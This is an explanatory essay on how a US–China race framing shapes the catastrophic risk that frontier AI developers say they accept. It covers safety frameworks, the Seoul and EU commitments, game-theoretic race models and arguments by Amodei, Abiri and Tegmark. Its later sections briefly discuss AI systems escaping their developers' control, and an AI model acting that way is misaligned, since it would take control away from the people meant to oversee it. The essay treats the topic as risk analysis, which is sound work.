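# The race with China and the AI risk that developers say they will accept

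## What is the race framing, and what is a stated acceptable risk?

A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of several of these frontier developers have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control over it. Companies that give such warnings have also told governments that slowing down would hand the future to China.

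In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and fifteen other companies promised not to build a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing. At the same hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, finds that people in both parties, in government and in civil society share the view that any regulation must leave the country able to outcompete China.

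A company can, without contradicting itself, promise to stop at some level of danger and want rules that let it move quickly below that level. It is harder to tell whether the wish to stay ahead has changed the level at which the company would stop. Answering that requires being precise about what the race argument is and what risk the company has said it will accept.

### Three claims in one argument

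The race framing is the argument that a rival state is close behind in AI, that it would be very bad if the rival won, and that caution at home helps the rival win. In the American debate, the rival is nearly always China. Speakers tend to treat the three claims as one, although each needs its own evidence.

The claim that China is close is about the state of the technology, and China could be close without trying to win. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, made a version of this claim when it described America's technological predominance as "under threat" (quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, 2022). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who call the US–China race largely a fiction and say the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. But *Superintelligence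 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if the story of a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to race.

The claim that a Chinese victory would be very bad is a judgement about politics and values. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described it as an assumption that the United States would build better values into its AI than China would. People who prefer Western values can still disagree about how bad losing would be. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI firms. Running it left the researchers more worried about a race and more willing to accept a Chinese win, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. In their games, China often won when the players had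 reduced safety risks as far as they could. This result reflects how participants imagine China and is little evidence of how Beijing would behave. The researchers' view that losing with autonomy intact is far better than a global catastrophe does not depend on it.

The claim that caution would lose the United States its lead is a prediction about policy. Whether it is right depends on the kind of caution and on how far ahead of the best Chinese models the best American ones are. A developer with a nine-month lead can use three months for safety tests and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead cannot. Some writers reject the prediction altogether. In a 2026 article that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, Mohammed Hosseini and Laura Caroli recommend more AI regulation, local and global, as a way to drive American innovation.

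A person can therefore accept one of these claims without the others. A senator might think China is close and dangerous and still believe that mandatory testing would not set the United States back. An engineer might fear a Chinese victory but think it remote, and so conclude that there is time to be careful. Even someone who accepts all three claims has not said how much extra danger from AI itself would be acceptable for the sake of staying ahead.

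### Estimate, criterion and accepted risk

Suppose the head of an AI company tells an interviewer that there is a 25 per cent chance of AI ending in catastrophe. He has given a risk estimate, a statement of how likely he thinks catastrophe is. He has not said what probability, if any, would make him stop. His decision to continue does not show this either, because his estimate presumably covers what every developer does, and he may believe that his own withdrawal would leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

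An acceptance criterion is a stated condition or level of risk beyond which a developer says it will not train, use or release a model. Older industries express such criteria in numbers, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Each rule specifies an event, a unit of exposure and a limit. The imagined executive gave a number without defining catastrophe or stating a period or a limit.

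The accepted risk is a third quantity, the risk that a company actually runs by going ahead. Nobody observes it directly. For example, a company might forbid itself to release any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a mass-casualty attack. If its staff estimate the chance for a new model at 0.5 per cent but the true figure is 3 per cent, the company can release the model in good faith and still run three times the risk it said it would tolerate. A company can also run much less risk than its rule allows, because it is cautious or has nothing dangerous to release.

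Frontier developers state their criteria mainly in safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under a typical rule, once tests show that a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the company must add specified protections or restrict the model. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, over half of them that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

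These rules rarely contain a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that where companies had defined what was too risky to release, they had based the definition on what a model can do rather than on how likely harm was. Two years later Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual form. Such thresholds are attractive because a laboratory can test whether a model solves a virology problem but cannot test how often someone will use the answer to start an epidemic. However, the danger of a capability also depends on who is trying to misuse it and what defences exist, and capability thresholds often leave those conditions out. They also make it hard to compare a percentage stated by a company's leader with the company's written rule, since the rule is usually not expressed as a probability.

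### Total and marginal risk

A criterion also needs to specify whose risk it counts. Total risk is the danger created by everyone, while marginal risk is what one developer adds to the danger that others would create anyway.

Whether a limit applies to total risk or only to the risk a developer's own model adds can determine whether the model may be released. Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing a model if the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would then be above 1 per cent. A rival releases a model of similar ability without safeguards, and the chance rises to 3 per cent. As a limit on total risk, the rule now forbids release. But the developer could decide that the 1 per cent was a limit on what its own model adds. With the rival's model already in circulation, that is perhaps a tenth of a percentage point, so release is permitted. The developer can then release its model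 when the total risk is three times the level at which it had promised to stop, without changing the figure in its rule.

The case for counting marginal risk is serious. If a new model adds nothing to what a malicious user can already get, withholding it protects nobody and restricting it is disproportionate. This argument has been most prominent for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would scale precautions to how a release compares with the best closed models: the most intensive testing and outside audit for releases that surpass them, standard evaluations for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. It concedes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so claims of low marginal risk often lack supporting measurements. The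 scale also shifts as the best closed models improve, so a model that calls for an outside audit this year may qualify for lighter measures next year without having become any less capable.

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts the argument from proportion on the condition that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk. Without one, small increases in risk accumulate indefinitely, until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous system in what looks like a minor step. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, and the developer compares only those two, the risk more than doubles in eight generations.

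Comparing risk with a baseline can set a strict standard. European transport regulators use a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which keeps the standard from falling by requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers choose among several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. When developers use competitors' models as the baseline, the least careful competitor can lower the standard for the rest.

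A race could change a developer's commitment without the developer announcing that it will accept more risk. OpenAI's framework contains a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a requirement because of what a rival does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the trigger as another developer's release that may "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm". A Chinese release could raise that baseline as easily as an American one. The clause also has conditions, including that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

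### Where developers are expected to say what they accept

Two international texts include a request that companies put their limits in writing. Sixteen companies agreed to the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The pledge therefore included companies from both sides of the race with China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

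In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would, "unless adequately mitigated", be "deemed intolerable". The companies also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not "keep risks below the thresholds".

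On its face, this commitment limits the risk a model may pose after safeguards and makes no allowance for what rivals have already released. But the companies kept considerable discretion. They may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or "other relevant risk factors", and they judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is low enough. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in the same statement that a voluntary commitment would need other regulatory measures alongside it.

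The European Union went further with its *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", which the glossary defines as the tests a company sets in its framework to judge whether its models' systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

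The code separates estimating risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under one measure, a company estimates the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Under another, it states and justifies its criterion for acceptable risk, then applies it with a safety margin in case, for example, tests understate a model's abilities or users get around safeguards. The margin partly addresses the gap between estimated and accepted risk. For four named dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation), the criterion must consist of measurable tiers based on capabilities, so here too capability is used in place of probability. The code sets no maximum probability of disaster, and each company proposes its own criterion.

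The code also allows for the marginal view. A company need not apply the chapter's security protections to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. Once a strong open model exists, from China or anywhere else, that duty no longer applies to any weaker model.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Its safety chapter is relevant only to companies that build the most advanced models, which the drafters assumed would number between 5 and 15 worldwide. xAI signed only that chapter. Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, is not on the list. Meta had also signed in Seoul but declined the European code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, while the US administration accused the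 Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

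## Why would a race with China justify accepting more risk?

A developer with no rivals could respond to a dangerous model by waiting until it knew how to make the model safe. With a rival close behind, waiting is also dangerous, because the rival may finish first and may be less careful or have worse aims. Someone who takes both dangers seriously may therefore accept a level of risk they would otherwise have refused, even though they want to avoid a catastrophe as much as before.

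### The break-even risk

A short calculation illustrates the reasoning. The numbers are invented, and the formula does not come from a developer or from the works discussed below.

Give a safe outcome led by one's own side a value of 1, and a catastrophe a value of 0. A developer that goes ahead now arrives first and runs a risk p of catastrophe, so going ahead is worth 1 − p. If it waits, its own risk falls to p0, but with probability q the rival arrives first. The rival's AI then causes a catastrophe with probability r. If it does not, the outcome is safe but led by the rival, and the developer values that at v, somewhere between 0 and 1. The two choices are equally good when p equals

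p* = 1 − [(1 − q)(1 − p0) + q(1 − r)v]

The expression in square brackets is the value of waiting. Going ahead is better than waiting if its risk is below p* and worse if its risk is above p*. Suppose that waiting would cut the developer's own risk to 2 per cent and that the rival would run a risk of 20 per cent.

| Chance that the rival arrives first if the developer waits (q) | Value of a safe outcome led by the rival (v) | Break-even risk (p*) |
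|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 10.2% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 9.8% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 26.6% |

The developer has the same attitude to risk in every row, giving catastrophe a value of 0 and picking the option with the higher expected value. Yet the risk it will accept rises more than thirteenfold from the first row to the last, because its beliefs change about how close the rival is and how bad the rival's victory would be.

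Part of that rise has to do with safety and part with politics. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe, not about who won, would set v at 1. With q at 30 per cent, their break-even risk would be 7.4 per cent, which is also the total chance of catastrophe if the developer waits. Below that level, going ahead makes catastrophe less likely. Someone who sets v at 0.2 will go ahead at up to 26.6 per cent, and so accepts as much as 19 percentage points of additional catastrophe risk to remove a 24 per cent chance that the rival wins safely. Even if a rival's safe victory were worth nothing, the break-even risk would rise only to 31.4 per cent.

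The calculation assumes that a developer who goes ahead is certain to arrive first, but a rival that sees the developer hurrying may hurry too. If the rival still won 20 per cent of the time, the break-even risk in the last row would fall from 26.6 to about 12 per cent. The calculation also leaves out agreements. If each side could verify that the other was waiting, q would be close to zero and the break-even risk would return to about 2 per cent.

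The comparison between going ahead and waiting also leaves out partial delay. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 20 per cent risk. On the last row's assumptions, going ahead is worth 0.80, which is better than the 0.73 for waiting. But a short delay that cut the developer's own risk to 5 per cent, and gave the rival only a 5 per cent chance of overtaking, would be worth 0.91. Someone who considers only the two extremes can therefore choose wrongly even if their estimates are correct.

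### A race in which every team reacts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model centred on how rivals react to each other. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

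A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, while a small µ means that a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So 1 − e is equivalent to v in the calculation above, and a v of 0.2 corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

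They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Each team weighs the trade-off that lowering safety slightly raises both its chance of winning and the chance that its victory ends in disaster. When µ/(en) is below 1, doubling either the enmity, e, or the number of teams halves the level of safety.

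If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. The second team could win by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's, but it would then run a greater risk of disaster. The leader can raise its own safety to Δ/e, where e measures the second team's hostility, before the second team finds that gamble worthwhile. The leader can therefore be more careful when its lead is bigger or its rival is less hostile.

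The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages describe an artificial race and don't forecast a real one, so the direction of the changes is more interesting than the figures themselves. Halving enmity makes the race safer whatever the teams know, and so does making skill more important. Knowledge makes it more dangerous, and the race is never safer than when teams know neither their own strength nor anyone else's. Teams may instead know only their own strength (private information) or everyone's (full information). Full information is the safer of these two when skill counts for little and enmity is low,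 as in the second row, but private information is safer when skill counts for more and enmity is high, as in the third. With private information, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. With full information, even a strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption of total ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the task was. Today anyone can compare American and Chinese models on public tests, which brings the real race closer to the last column, where a leader that learns its rival is just behind takes fewer precautions. A leader that wrongly believed its rival was close would presumably do the same, so an exaggerated account of China's progress could make American developers less careful.

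Adding teams usually raises the danger too. With µ and e both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a lot, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. The number of teams matters for a race between countries because several American companies are also racing one another, and a wide national lead over China would leave the race among them as close as before.

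The model's harshest assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that developers may need some safety just to build something that works in the real world. To the extent that they do, the model overstates the temptation to skimp on safety. The model also includes no government that could impose a minimum level of safety on every team. Armstrong and colleagues do mention agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, along with building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

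### What a lead could buy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most developed case for staying ahead of China. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about how powerful AI could benefit medicine and economic development. He did not expect AI to automatically advance peace or democracy, because it would help propagandists and secret police as readily as anyone else. He argued that democracies should be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, because "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate."

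His "current guess" at how to do this was an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* notes that the chip restrictions had already begun, and says the new part of the plan was using AI's benefits as an inducement.

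Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* followed in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He said he wanted to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, but did not want to deny their people the medical and economic benefits of AI.

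In these two essays the lead is a source of power. Amodei said it could also give a country time to work on safety, in an interview that Jordan Schneider published on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025). If the two countries were neck and neck, he said, each would have strong reason to keep pushing ahead. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". But a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the gap by holding the rival back, whereas acceleration at home uses up the time available for being careful.

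This is the strongest form of the race framing because it can lead to more caution. In the illustrative calculation, a low opinion of Chinese rule (a low v) raises the acceptable risk, but effective export controls reduce the chance that China arrives first (q). If they cut that chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the break-even risk falls from 26.6 to 10.2 per cent. *Racing to the Precipice* also supports the argument, since the leader in its model acts more safely as its lead grows. Amodei can therefore intensely fear a Chinese victory and still consistently ask developers to accept less risk, provided that the lead exists and someone uses it to improve safety.

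Neither condition is certain to hold, and Amodei told Schneider that the plan "may be futile, it may not work out". He thought that the United States would also need to accelerate somewhat, which would leave less time for safety. He said that one law could bind all American companies, but he saw no comparable mechanism between the two countries, and he was sceptical of agreements with China without far stronger evidence of danger. He still thought that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, and that countries should pursue them for that gain.

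In the race model, holding a rival back can also make the leader less safe if it makes the rival more hostile. The enmity that matters in the formula Δ/e is the rival's, because the rival decides whether to gamble. If export controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark made a different argument against the entente. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task as well as a person, a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides lose this one as soon as either finishes. He argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and that a Western rush to build it virtually guarantees a Chinese one. If he is right,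 the risk of going ahead would be far above the 31.4 per cent ceiling, and a developer should wait even if it saw nothing good in a safe outcome led by China.

Tegmark wants each country to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Development of AI that people can control would continue at full speed, while AGI would wait until its makers could give quantitative guarantees. A reader replying to *The Hopium Wars* said the disagreement was over whether loss of control is more likely, and more dangerous, than something close to permanent authoritarianism. The reader suspected that Amodei thought authoritarianism was more likely unless someone acted to prevent it. Tegmark's case depends heavily on his pessimism about control, which he defends by pointing to the state of the research and challenging others to publish a workable plan.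 Someone who put the risk of going ahead at 5 per cent could accept everything he writes about the structure of the race and still want to take part in it.

Other critics questioned the choice that Amodei presents. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* would pick an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but denied that these are the only options. The magazine Current Affairs called the division into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and objected to handing such power to an American government that it regards as aggressive. That objection challenges the value of 1 that the calculation gives to a safe outcome led by one's own side. If a safe American victory deserves a lower value, the gap between an American and a Chinese victory shrinks, and so does the extra risk worth taking to secure the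 American one.

### Does deregulation secure the lead?

Amodei wants to use the lead to make room for caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, examines the opposite policy of giving up caution to get a lead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The reasoning is that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and fix the problems later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

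Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that they narrowed because AI knowledge spreads easily. Developers openly released about two thirds of the foundation models of 2023, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

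The figures show convergence, but they do not measure a lead in months. People can like two chatbots almost equally even when one is much better at the long technical tasks that matter to an army or a laboratory. The gap on an exam like MMLU must also shrink as the best models near a perfect score. Abiri's best-known example is DeepSeek, which he says matched an OpenAI model with about $6 million of training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though he grants that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Amodei, however, argues that one of Anthropic's own leading models cost a few tens of millions of dollars, that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, and that costs were already falling about fourfold a year. On his account, DeepSeek was on the existing trend or behind it.

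They disagree about chips for a similar reason. Abiri takes DeepSeek's success with restricted chips as a sign that clever engineering can overcome export controls. Amodei answers that the controls were not designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that their test will come when training needs millions. Results from early 2025 could not show which of them was right.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for tracking data cut the time to clear data for use by more than half. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's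 weakness in technology more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration than to digital regulation.

These cases disprove the claim that all oversight is ruinously slow, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to test a frontier model. The drug example could even support the other side, since a ten-month review is long in a field where, by Abiri's own account, leads last for months. He includes an investor survey in his early evidence from AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets, which are a different market. He also points out that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. This is good evidence that Chinese companies operate under rules, but it also shows regulation causing the kind of delay that American companies fear. Abiri adds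 that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. He accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banks' compliance costs after the Dodd-Frank Act.

The first two assumptions are in tension. The shorter the lead, the more any delay matters to someone who thinks first place is decisive, but the less time the winner has to turn the lead into anything lasting. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. The decision therefore depends on his third assumption.

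Abiri argues that racing without safeguards makes a country less safe at every stage. In the near term, it leaves cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation unchecked. Later, it helps groups build biological weapons they could never have built alone, and in the long run it pushes developers to deploy AGI that nobody can control. Because the technology spreads, adversaries soon get the same capabilities, while the harm from careless release may be permanent. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, because one country's weak safeguards endanger every other country and a lead of a few months in AI doesn't protect anyone from an epidemic.

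Abiri overstates the last step of his argument when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable systems, since it could raise the chance without making it certain. He also argues against an extreme position. A government might speed up permits for power stations and drop overlapping state laws while keeping mandatory tests for biological risk, and his argument would apply to only part of that programme. Defenders of the race reply that the advantages of a lead build on one another. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that whoever led first in AI would become impossible to catch.

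### The dangers of the race itself

Abiri doubts that a lead would last, but Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung take seriously the possibility that it would be decisive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, they consider AI far more capable than any human, which some writers think could let one state dominate the world. They find three dangers in racing to build it: America might lose, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the technology.

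The first danger is that the United States could lose, since at most one side can win. Policymakers who defend racing by describing the horrors of a Chinese victory have to consider that a race they provoke may end in one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground may be tempted to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities can't be counted as missiles can, so two governments may each believe that they would win. A state that fears its rival's AI will soon find its submarines and mobile launchers, or perfect a missile defence, would also have a reason to strike before its nuclear deterrent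 became worthless. The illustrative calculation leaves out the risk of war. If going ahead brought a 5 per cent chance of a war as bad as any other catastrophe, the break-even risk in the calculation's last row would fall from 26.6 to about 23 per cent.

The paper reports several replies. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from attacks that even a superintelligence would struggle to carry out. Others think espionage would soon erase any advantage. AI might also help monitor arms-control agreements and reduce misjudgement. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make leaders quick to attack. An older argument for supremacy, which Abiri traces to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, holds that overwhelming power keeps the peace because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Even if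 Organski was right about states that already have such power, a rival may prefer to fight before the other side gains it.

The third danger, loss of control, has no close equivalent in earlier arms races, because a country that built a better missile could expect to keep control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that competition encourages both sides to skimp on safety and safety rules, and that a system which escaped its developers' control might end up ruling every country, including the one that won the race. It recommends that the United States work on AI safety alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race. Safety work at home reduces the risk of the United States going ahead, whatever China does. Cooperation could also reduce the risk from a Chinese system, which people who frame AI development as a race usually treat as fixed.

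## How did the race enter AI leaders' arguments, and does it describe China?

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, traces American fears of losing a race to that year. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon published a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Over the next seven years, AI leaders cited the race to ask for very different things, and they did not always mention the danger of AI itself.

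### Money, contracts and lighter rules, 2017–2022

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman was already making a stronger claim in private in 2017. He warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This secondhand account describes the danger of falling behind China but doesn't mention AI escaping human control. In 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent analyst of Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that they still found no sign of a major Chinese investment of the kind Altman described.

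OpenAI's public position was nearly the opposite. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically happen once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A Chinese state project would probably never have met the condition on values, so the promise did not rule out a race with China. But the Charter described racing as a danger in itself, a year after Altman had reportedly used a race to argue for funding from officials.

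Other companies used China as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of Facebook users. As Transformer recounts, he warned that if the United States held back technologies like facial recognition, Chinese companies working under different rules would pull ahead.

Defence suppliers that warned about China also wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, which prepares the data that developers use to train their models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, although private investment was far higher in the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the data-analysis company Palantir, whose chief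 executive Alex Karp gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings seem to have helped the companies sell their products, though generals who independently feared China might have bought them anyway.

Critics objected early to talk of an AI race. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could do harm whether or not anyone was racing, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeated the warning. The concern was that developers who believed in the race would start to see ethical considerations as impediments and stop cooperating with researchers elsewhere.

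Concerns in government about dangerous AI and about China merged around 2021. Paul Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that an early interest in preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI became a focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse it or reach AGI first. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Someone with his background could see slowing China as a safety measure in itself, which it would not have been when the worry was misuse by anyone.

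### Extinction warnings and Andreessen's reply, 2023

After the release of ChatGPT, AI leaders began to warn publicly of catastrophe. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the technology could go badly wrong, and asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models. He also said American leadership was critical, but he did not treat it as a reason to avoid licensing.

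Two weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement proposes no policy and does not mention a rival country. Its signatories included the Chinese computer scientists Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi.

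Dario Amodei discussed both the race with China and the risks of AI before the Senate in July. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He first recommended securing the supply chain for AI chips, to protect the American lead and keep the technology from dangerous users. He also asked for a testing and auditing system that would apply to American companies, including his own.

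Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, had answered the warnings in June with an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He thought the idea that AI would decide to kill people was a category error, and wanted companies free to build AI as fast as they could. "The single greatest risk of AI", he wrote, was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. Altman and Amodei had warned that AI might cause a catastrophe whoever controlled it, while Andreessen saw the grave risk in a Chinese victory. By that reasoning, a safety rule that slowed American companies would add to the risk.

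### From *Situational Awareness* to Wang's advertisement, 2024–2025

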